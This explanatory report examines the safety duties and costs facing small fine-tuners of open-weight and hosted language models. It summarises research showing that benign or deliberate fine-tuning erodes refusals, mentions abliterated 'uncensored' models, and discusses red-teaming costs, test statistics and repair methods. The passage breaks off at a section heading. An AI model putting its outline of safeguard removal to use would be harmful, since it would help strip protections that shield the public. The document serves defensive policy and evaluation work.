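# Can small fine-tuners bear responsibility for the safety of the models they modify?

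## Who fine-tunes AI models, and why does safety become their problem?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. A company that wants a chatbot to know its products, or a laboratory that wants a model to answer medical questions, almost always starts from a model someone else built, because building one from scratch costs far more. The organisation that trained and released the original model is the upstream developer, and whoever adapts it is the fine-tuner (legal texts often use "downstream developer" or "downstream modifier"). The result is a derivative model.

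Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. The upstream developer tested the safety of the original model, and those results may no longer hold for the altered one. Someone has to find and repair the damage. That could be the fine-tuner, the upstream developer, the sites that host models for download, or a public body that supplies free tools. The choice matters most to small fine-tuners, who have the least money and staff.

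### How a model gets its safe behaviour

The upstream developer first pre-trains a language model by having it predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text and correcting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each error. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge, some of which is dangerous. Later training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. This includes safety training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it refuses such requests. Much of the dangerous knowledge stays in the parameters, and further training can make it accessible again.

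Fine-tuning repeats the training process on a small scale. The fine-tuner supplies hundreds or thousands of examples of the desired behaviour, and a program adjusts the model's parameters until its answers move closer to those examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

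Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, cuts the cost further. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A single rented graphics card can handle the training for a small model. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that people can share separately from the model it modifies.

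A developer's control over fine-tuned versions of its model depends on how it releases the model. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. Other companies keep the parameters private and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet. The company can screen the dataset, test the modified model and cut off access. With an open-weight model, only the fine-tuner can screen the data and test the modified model before releasing it, and only the site hosting it can do much about it afterwards.

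### How ordinary data weakens refusals

In 2023 researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, according to their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). The altered model responded to requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, though the team had never trained it on those tasks. Sets of 10 to 100 examples written to make the model more obliging, with no explicitly harmful content, also broke safeguards, and content-moderation tools did not flag them. Fine-tuning on popular, benign datasets also made both models less safe, but to a smaller degree.

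The effect persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their main recipe used LoRA at rank 16 on only 1,600 benign examples. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and had other AI models judge the answers. In 84 of the 138 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on general instruction data, and to as much as 84% after full fine-tuning. The rate for Qwen3-32B, a larger model, rose less, from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% on the same kind of data.

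The type of data mattered a good deal. Training on three datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 LoRA runs on the seven main models. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did no harm, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. A fine-tuner would be unwise to rely on this pattern, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same maths dataset that left that model's refusals intact for Cao and colleagues. Differences in training settings or in the safety tests probably explain the conflict, and a small team can't easily know which result its own settings will reproduce. Even when Cao and colleagues repeated a run changing only the random seed, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.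 A fine-tuner can therefore find out how a particular run affected a model's safety only by testing the finished model.

Researchers now partly understand how fine-tuning weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect from the original model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, then applied it unchanged to every altered version. At the end of the user's request, the probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% in the versions with weakened refusals. The information that a request is harmful therefore survives, but the signal that normally precedes a refusal fades. Guo, Chen and colleagues similarly argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model. One plausible explanation is that hundreds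 of examples in which every request gets a helpful reply train the model to begin all its answers that way. However, Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the fading signal may accompany the loss of refusals without causing it.

### Accident and intent

Some people remove safeguards on purpose. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for measuring how well the safeguards of open-weight models survive modification, distinguishes malicious tampering, which aims for harmful or unrestricted behaviour, from accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a benign use and erodes its safeguards as a side effect. Malicious tampering did more damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means compliant, specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. For each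 method, the researchers searched through 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that left general ability largely intact, so 0.35 reflects a bad case of accidental tampering more than a typical one.

Some fine-tuners deliberately remove a model's safeguards and share the result publicly. In late 2026, the trending models list on Hugging Face, the largest site for uploading and downloading models, included several derivatives with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. (Abliteration suppresses the internal signal behind refusals.) One uncensored build of a Qwen image generator was listed with 2.18 million downloads.

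Accidental and deliberate removal of a model's safeguards call for different remedies. A fine-tuner who has broken a model's refusals by mistake usually wants to restore them, so a cheap test, clear instructions and a repair tool may be enough. A duty to test achieves little against someone who advertises a model as uncensored, because a bad result would only confirm that the refusals are gone. The available measures against deliberate removal are safeguards that resist tampering, removal of the model from hosting sites, and penalties for any resulting harm. Williams and colleagues likewise expect rules against catastrophic misuse to differ from rules against accidental harm.

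Some cases fall between the two. A business whose customers complain that its chatbot refuses innocent questions may train it to refuse less. The business knowingly weakens a safeguard, but for a respectable reason. The 2023 experiments with obliging but harmless examples suggest that such training can weaken safeguards far more than intended.

### How many fine-tuners there are

Nobody has an exact count. By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, including over 170,000 derived from Qwen, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of the company's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives added every day. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads,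 passing Meta, Google* (2026) reported in August that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, which may include models on other sites.

The number of derivative models is a poor measure of the number of fine-tuners, because one person can upload dozens of models and many derivatives involve no further training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees of fine-tunes, adapters, merges (blends of several models) and quantizations (compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware). Of the 18 models that descended directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations. The same family spanned five generations, so a fine-tuner may start from a model that a stranger damaged several steps earlier.

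Hub figures also leave out models that firms keep private and most fine-tuning done through services. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of those customers will have fine-tuned a model. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands in 2025. That looks low now, given that Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users in 2025 and a shift among them from downloading models towards making derivatives.

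Few of the models that fine-tuners make are widely used. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). But download counts don't measure what one determined person might do with an obscure model.

The people behind these models range from individuals and academics to multinational companies. Four imaginary fine-tuners can stand for the range:

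- A hobbyist rents a graphics card for an evening, trains an adapter on role-playing conversations and uploads it for free. She earns nothing from it and may never look at it again.
- A university group fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions and publishes the parameters with its paper so that others can check the results. A doctoral student does most of the work.
- A five-person startup sells a customer-service assistant to online shops. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on past support conversations and releases a new version every few weeks. Nobody on the team has a background in AI safety.
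- A large software firm adapts models for several hundred business customers, often with a separate version for each. It employs lawyers and a security team.

None of the four intends to remove safeguards. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that the hobbyist and the startup run the greater risk of doing so by accident, because they train on conversations, which resemble the instruction data that weakened refusals in most runs. Training on medical exam questions mostly did not weaken them. The large firm has the staff to run tests, but it has hundreds of versions to test.

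### What a safety duty could consist of

Williams and colleagues list six types of obligation that a law could place on downstream developers, a group they define broadly enough to include people who only build software around a model. The right-hand column below applies each type to the startup.

| Duty | Example from Williams and colleagues | What the startup might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register with an authority before modifying a model above a set compute threshold | File a form before training starts |
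| Testing and evaluation | Produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its setting | Put harmful requests to each new version and record the answers |
| Safeguards | Add safeguards, such as safety fine-tuning, if the original ones have changed | Retrain the model to refuse, or add a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs |
| Documentation | Update the upstream developer's documents to cover the modifications | Describe the training data and the test results |
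| Reporting | Monitor, record and report safety incidents to the upstream developer | Keep a log of incidents and pass them on |
| Internal policies | Keep a policy on how to comply with copyright law | Write the policy and make someone responsible for it |

How much responsibility fine-tuners should bear depends partly on how much harm it would prevent. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream modification "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to trace an injury to one change in a model. But the potential for harm is growing. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models now match the scores of the best closed ones on some benchmarks within two to five months, so fine-tuners have far more capable models to modify than they did in 2023.

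The six duties also differ in what they achieve. Registration lets a regulator know that a fine-tuner exists but doesn't change the model. Documentation is often missing, even though it sounds undemanding. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card, the page on which developers describe a model's uses and risks, and the cards tended to be shorter and more formulaic for models further removed from the original. Testing matters more than registration or documentation, because without it a fine-tuner cannot know whether the model needs realignment, the restoration of safe behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened. For a chat model, testing usually includes red-teaming, which means trying inputs designed to make the model behave harmfully.

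Williams and colleagues would place duties on upstream developers first, and they want any duties on fine-tuners to be proportionate to the change they made. A fine-tuner might amend the original documentation instead of writing its own, or show that the altered model stays within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case. Both options work only if the upstream developer has shared enough information. A fine-tuner who can access the model only through a company's service may also be unable to fix problems found in testing.

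## What does it cost to test a fine-tuned model?

A safety test costs from about ten dollars to more than a million, depending mainly on how much of the work people do and how specialised they are. The cheapest method is to give the model a fixed set of harmful prompts. Automated red-teaming costs more because a program has to search for new prompts, and using human experts costs even more. Tests for dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity are the most expensive to design, though not always to run.

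### Fixed prompt sets

The fine-tuner downloads a published set of harmful requests, runs them through the fine-tuned model and records the answers. A second AI model, the judge, classifies each answer as complying with the request or not, using written marking instructions. The fine-tuner needs a graphics card for about an hour, paid access to a judge model and enough programming skill to connect the two models. Somebody also has to read the answers the judge flags.

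Running AI models on short texts costs very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional language affects AI decisions, reports a total cost of $5.35 for 16,564 calls to eight models. The study was not a safety test, but its calls averaged under 600 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a request and a short answer. The 2,150 calls to Llama-3-8B cost 4 cents in total, and the 2,160 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model that could serve as a judge, cost $2.72.

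A fine-tuner who runs the altered model on rented hardware pays by the hour. Amazon's cloud service listed the H100, a high-end graphics card, at $6.88 an hour in September 2026, according to *AIProver* (2026), a paper on automated mathematics. An hour should be more than enough to generate 3,000 short answers from a model with 8 billion parameters.

In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model's safety without generating answers. Their program gives the model ordinary and adversarial prompts, records its internal activity just before it would begin to answer, and measures how much the two patterns differ. Across more than 40 models, the resulting safety rankings closely matched those from red-teaming, with less than 1% of the tokens and running costs.

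Making a ten-dollar test a hundred times cheaper saves less than ten dollars, but the method would help a fine-tuner who wants to check a model repeatedly during training, or a firm with hundreds of versions to test. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a fine-tuning service don't have, and it indicates which of two models is safer without giving a failure rate for either. Cao and colleagues found that a model can still register a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing, which is another reason to check any internal measure against real answers.

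### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes prompts, the model under test answers them and a judge scores the answers, usually over many rounds. Most of the expense comes from this repetition. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports two searches that together cost $115.85 in model access ($41.07 and $74.78) and took about 15.4 hours. The searches used no rented graphics cards, and 54–72% of the money went to judging, because three judge models scored every answer. Each search produced a reusable set of 200 prompts, and testing another model then cost only $1 to $3.

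That last price applies only after somebody has paid for the search and shared the prompts. Those prompts are another fixed set, developed against other people's models, so they may miss a weakness that a particular fine-tuning run introduced, and finding it may take a new search.

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one complete search at $500 to $1,000. The search took five days and used 120 hours on each of three types of graphics card, plus about $10 of model access. The target models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, a size that small fine-tuners often use. At Amazon's list price, the 120 hours on the H100 alone would cost $826, so a startup without cheaper hardware should expect to pay near the top of the range.

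Specialised tests can be cheap too. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built automated tests for medical uses. They report that model access cost roughly $8–12 for 100 robustness questions, which check whether a model keeps to correct medical reasoning under pressure, $10 for 415 questions on bias, $5 for 81 privacy scenarios, and $10–15 for a test for invented or inaccurate medical claims. If these are prices per model, the whole set costs $33–42. These figures exclude physicians' work writing questions and checking the judges, which a team reusing the tests would not have to pay for again.

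Automated testing still requires expertise, because someone has to install the research software, keep it running and decide what it should look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the same automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions. Its success rate varied with how long the instructions were, whether they included examples and how specifically they named the harm. Two honest teams could therefore spend the same amount testing the same model and report different failure rates.

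### Human red-teaming

People are better than a set of test prompts at noticing problems nobody listed in advance, but they are expensive and slow. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier works on red-teaming, 38 of which used people. Pay ranged from $38 for a session to $2,000 for experts, and the exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, describes a test by 127 paid remote workers in the United States. The bounty for testing one system on one of 19 task types was usually $510, shared among 17 people. At that rate, testing one system on all 19 task types would cost $9,690. The workers averaged 33 to 52 attempts per task, with more attempts on the better-defended systems, so a safer model takes longer to test.

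Annotating red-teaming conversations can take as long as producing them. In *STAR* (2024), participants spent 1,614 hours red-teaming and 1,622 hours annotating the conversations. Even at an assumed $20 an hour, those 3,236 hours would cost about $65,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic invited 405 people to test a set of guard models and paid out $95,000, with up to $15,000 for a single report.

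A startup is more likely to hire a security firm for a few days. On the British government's online marketplace, Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* service costs £950 to £1,250 a day. Another supplier's rate card, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, at £1,600 for an eight-hour day. Five days would cost £4,750 to £8,000. American prices look similar. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that firms typically charge $100–300 an hour for penetration testers, or $4,000–12,000 for a 40-hour week. These rates are for security specialists, who may know little about self-harm or medical advice.

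### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures what a model could help someone do if it did not refuse, such as produce a pathogen or break into a network. Designing one requires specialists who understand the threat, and sometimes secure handling of the questions. The European Commission's AI Office offered €9.08 million for such work in a tender with six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth €1.8 million and the one for cyber offence €2 million, according to *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the €1.8 million lot and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.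 These sums are therefore the price of building tests and applying them to many models, not of testing one.

Running a finished test can be cheap. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters cost about $0.75 to $1.00 per attempt on most cybersecurity challenges, while GPT-4.5, an expensive closed model, cost as much as $175. Biology tests are harder to automate, and experts' time is expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats its biology safeguards across a whole set of questions.

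Most small fine-tuners have little reason to repeat capability tests. Training on customer-service conversations should add no knowledge of pathogens, so the upstream developer's results remain informative, provided that the developer measured what the model could do with its refusals disabled. A team that fine-tunes on virology papers or exploit code has more reason to repeat the tests, but it might struggle to find an independent tester even if it could afford one. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which leading developers describe their models' tests. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly.

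### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of a large pool of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts from it independently. The chance that every answer is safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If every answer is safe, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three.

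A model that passes 300 prompts without a failure could still fail on 1% of the pool, and one that passes 3,000 could still fail on 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995. At Gautam and colleagues' figure of $1 to $3 for 200 prompts, or about a cent each, the extra 2,700 prompts would add only about $27.

Accidental damage from fine-tuning is often large enough to show up much sooner. The lowest failure rate that Cao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on general instructions was 34%. At that rate, a tester who ran ten independent prompts would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no failures. A hobbyist can therefore catch a serious loss of refusals at almost no cost. Small changes take far more prompts to detect. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each of two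 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%.

All these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, and real sets contain many variations on a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Asking the same question five times doesn't produce five independent tests either.

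A tester can't always get more certainty by paying for more prompts, because there may not be enough distinct ones. Bounding a failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 29,956 prompts with no failures. Judging them would cost about $300, which a startup could afford, but the largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's audit has only 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that for rare but catastrophic harms, a prompt test with no failures is close to uninformative, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

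The rule of three doesn't apply to expert red-teaming, because an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the model's last answer, has run one trial, not 100. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the expert's approach separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the approach instead breaks 85% of acceptably safe models, a failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. Testers seldom know these rates, though they could estimate the first by trying their approach on models already known to be unsafe.

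### Mistakes by the judge

Judge models miss some harmful answers. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed 21 of one model's 85 harmful answers (24.7%). Gautam and colleagues' three-judge panel missed a smaller share when compared with human labels, between 5.5% and 19.2% depending on the dataset.

If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after a clean run of n prompts becomes 3/(ns). With 300 prompts and a judge that misses 24.7% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 1% to 1.3%, and about 400 prompts bring it back to 1%. Adding prompts compensates for the misses only if they are random. A judge that never flags a particular kind of harm, such as encouragement to self-harm written in slang, will still miss it with 30,000 prompts.

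False alarms add work because somebody has to read them before reporting a result. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless answers, depending on the model. At a rate of 2%, a perfectly safe model would produce about six false alarms in 300 prompts and 60 in 3,000.

The marking instructions affect the balance between false alarms and missed failures. Gautam and colleagues began with a published set under which, on average, only 66.5% of flagged answers were actually harmful. Their stricter version raised that to 91.3%, but reduced the share of harmful answers the judges caught from 90.6% to 86.0%. A small team that can read every flagged answer might reasonably prefer the looser version, since a false alarm takes two minutes to check and a missed failure may reach the public.

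When the judge flags too many answers to read, a tester can correct the total for the judge's errors. Pan and colleagues did this in one of their tests, using the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge flags a share q of all answers, catches a share s of harmful ones and passes a share t of harmless ones, the estimated failure rate is (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1). For example, if the judge flags 5% of answers, catches 86% of harmful ones and passes 98% of harmless ones, the estimate is about 3.6%. The tester still has to check a sample by hand to estimate s and t.

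### Harms outside the test

When a model passes every prompt in a test, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Three hundred prompts spread evenly over ten kinds of harm leave 30 for each, so the model could still fail on nearly 10% of the prompts of any one kind. Lowering that limit to 1% for every kind takes 3,000 prompts in total. The test sets no upper limit on the failure rate for kinds of harm it omits.

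Kaur also compared two well-known test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly deliberate, because test prompts are written to imitate attackers rather than ordinary customers. But it means that a model that fails on 1% of test prompts may fail on a different share of the harmful requests a product receives.

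Some omissions come from the people who build the test sets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners and concluded that their ideas of risk tend to overlook where a model is used, how people interact with it and who those people are. Risks can also build up over several turns or appear in other languages. The hobbyist's role-playing model could pass a set of single English questions and still encourage a distressed user's harmful thoughts over a long exchange. A customer-service assistant may be more likely to disclose another customer's order than to explain how to build a bomb. A fine-tuner can write 50 prompts for such cases in an afternoon, and they may be more useful than another 500 from a public set.

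### A year's budget for three fine-tuners

Published prices make it possible to estimate what the hobbyist, the university group and the startup would spend in a year. Each new version needs its own test, even when the training data hasn't changed, because two runs on the same data can differ widely in safety. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- All three fine-tune text models of about 8 billion parameters and test the original model once for comparison. The hobbyist releases four adapters a year, the university group three models, and the startup 17 versions, or one about every three weeks.
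- A prompt test takes one hour on an H100 at $6.88, plus one cent per prompt for judging. The prompts are free, and the larger test combines several public sets.
- The university group also runs the four medical tests on each model, at $33–42 and two further H100 hours.
- The startup runs an automated search every quarter at $500–1,000, and once a year hires outside specialists for five days at £950–1,600 a day. A pound is worth $1.30.
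- Setting up takes the hobbyist 8 hours, the university group 20 and the startup 40. Each model then takes them 1, 6 and 3 hours respectively, including two minutes for each false alarm at a rate of 2%. Each automated search takes the startup another 8 hours.
- Working time is worth $50 an hour, close to a penetration tester's average salary. Repairs, legal advice and paperwork are extra.

| | Hobbyist | University group | Startup |
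|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested, including the original | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Prompts per model | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Prompt tests | $49 | $148 | $664 |
| Medical tests | none | $187–223 | none |
| Automated searches | none | none | $2,000–4,000 |
| Outside specialists | none | none | $6,175–10,400 |
| Total spending | $49 | $335–371 | about $8,800–15,100 |
| Own working time | 13 hours | 44 hours | 126 hours |
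| Value of that time | $650 | $2,200 | $6,300 |

For hobbyists and university groups, the main burden of testing is time. Thirteen hours is a lot to ask of someone who trains an adapter in an evening and gives it away, and most of that time goes into setting up the first test. A ready-made test that took almost no effort to run would help them far more than cheaper computing. Computing is getting cheaper anyway. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance at between ninefold and 900-fold.

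The startup's testing bill depends mostly on choices that a rule could make for it. Prompt tests alone would cost $664 and take 94 hours. At Gautam and colleagues' prices, searches would add $164–299 a year instead of $2,000–4,000, if their method worked as well on the startup's model. The large software firm's problem would be time, because testing each of its 300 customer versions once with 3,000 prompts would cost about $11,000 but take 900 hours.

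The cost depends more on how often the testing has to be repeated than on anything else. If the startup had to hire specialists for five days before each of its 17 releases, it would pay £80,750–136,000 a year, or roughly $105,000–177,000. The testing would also take up one week of every three-week release cycle. If the startup instead had to run a prompt test on every version, with human testing only once a year or after a major change, it would pay specialists less than a tenth as much.

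## What does it take to restore safety after fine-tuning?

A team that finds fine-tuning has weakened its model's refusals can usually attempt a repair for a few dollars of compute. It can mix safety examples into the training data, restrict what training may change, correct the model after training, or screen its conversations with a separate guard model. All four approaches have sharply reduced harmful answers in published experiments. It is harder to choose the right examples and to notice when a repair has made the model less useful, and both tasks need skilled people.

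### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The fine-tuner retrains the original model, this time with harmful requests and refusals mixed in with the task examples. Upstream developers rarely publish their own safety examples, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) extracts substitutes from the model itself. A program prompts the model to produce requests it would refuse in 38 areas, such as fraud and self-harm. The program discards near-duplicates and irrelevant requests, has the model answer the rest, and uses a guard model to check the answers. Where the model complied with a harmful request, the program prompts it to refuse and keeps the refusal as a training example.

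Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five datasets of maths, reasoning and medical questions, using 7,168 to 10,240 examples each time. The model gave harmful answers to 3.73% of test prompts before fine-tuning and an average of 6.28% afterwards. When safety examples made up 10% of the training data, the rate fell to 0.58%. Task accuracy changed by less than one point on every dataset. Creating the safety examples took about 13 minutes on one H100, which costs $1.49 at Amazon's price.

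Most of the improvement came from the corrected failures. When they were dropped instead of corrected, the harmful rate was 4.99%. *DataRx* (2026) likewise reports that a model learns little from examples it already refuses. More safety data can also make a model less safe. When safety data made up 30% of the mixture, harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after maths training. Results also varied between models. Mistral-7B's harmful rate fell from 45.5% to 13.7%, but its accuracy on medical questions dropped by four points.

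### Restricting what training may change

Another approach is to restrict the training itself. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) sets the goal of minimising errors on the task while keeping the change in the model's responses to harmful prompts below a limit, ε.

One way to preserve safety is to limit how fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, g, which indicates how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. *SafeAnchor* (2026) removes the part of the gradient that would disturb refusals. If the columns of a matrix V represent the directions of change that matter most for safety, the program replaces g with g − VVᵀg. The model then learns the task without moving its parameters in those directions. This can slow learning when the task needs the same directions, so the method relaxes the restriction in layers that matter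 less for safety.

ConstrainedSFT, a method from 2025, instead limits how far training can shift the first few words of an answer, where a model usually either refuses or starts to comply. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned to write database queries. The share of malicious requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 15.4% to 3.3%, and the score on the database task from 99.4 to 98.5. The restriction added a quarter of an hour of computing on one graphics card. Zhang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so its inventors might get better results.

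### Repairing the finished model

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require repeating the original fine-tuning. They train the fine-tuned model for ten passes on a single example, a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a refusal. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to summarise chat conversations had raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 30.9%. The repair reduced that rate to zero on 330 test prompts and left the summarisation score unchanged at 71.3. It took about a minute on a model with 7 billion parameters.

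One example can be enough to restore safety because different refusals push the parameters in much the same direction. Zhang and colleagues broke the gradient from a safety example into directions and found that 20 of them accounted for 92% of its strength in Llama-3.1-8B. Those directions largely matched the ones from an average over a whole set of safety examples. The choice of example still matters. In a version of Llama-2-7B they had deliberately corrupted, a general refusal cut harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware cut them only to 16.4%.

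An older method, SafeLoRA (2024), requires no further training. It finds the directions in which safety training changed the original model by subtracting the parameters before that training from those after it. Where the fine-tuner's adapter departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council applied SafeLoRA to Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) and found that the loss of accuracy varied. On school maths, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On science questions, the safest version reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 67.7%, while harmful answers fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%.

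A fine-tuner who plans to compress the model anyway can combine compression with the safety repair. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the compression settings so that the model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones again. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on general instructions of which a tenth were malicious, harmful answers fell from 44.2% to 8.7% and general knowledge scores fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair takes 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a gaming card that a hobbyist might own.

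### Putting a guard model around the system

A guard model blocks harmful requests or answers without changing the damaged model. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, to screen prompts sent to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had not fine-tuned. When they blocked every prompt that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, the share of 720 harmful prompts that received an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The harmless prompts were designed to resemble dangerous ones, so a guard should refuse a smaller share of ordinary customers' requests.

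The researchers also tried blocking only prompts rated at least 90% likely to be harmful, and checking the model's answers to prompts rated between 30% and 90%. This reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 4.0%, but 5.6% of harmful prompts got an answer. They did not measure the delay this added. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guards, so a poorly chosen guard could add more than a second to every reply.

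A guard protects only the system it is installed around. The startup can use one because its customers reach the model through a server the startup controls. But anyone who downloads the hobbyist's adapter or the university group's model can run it without a guard.

### What a repair would cost the startup

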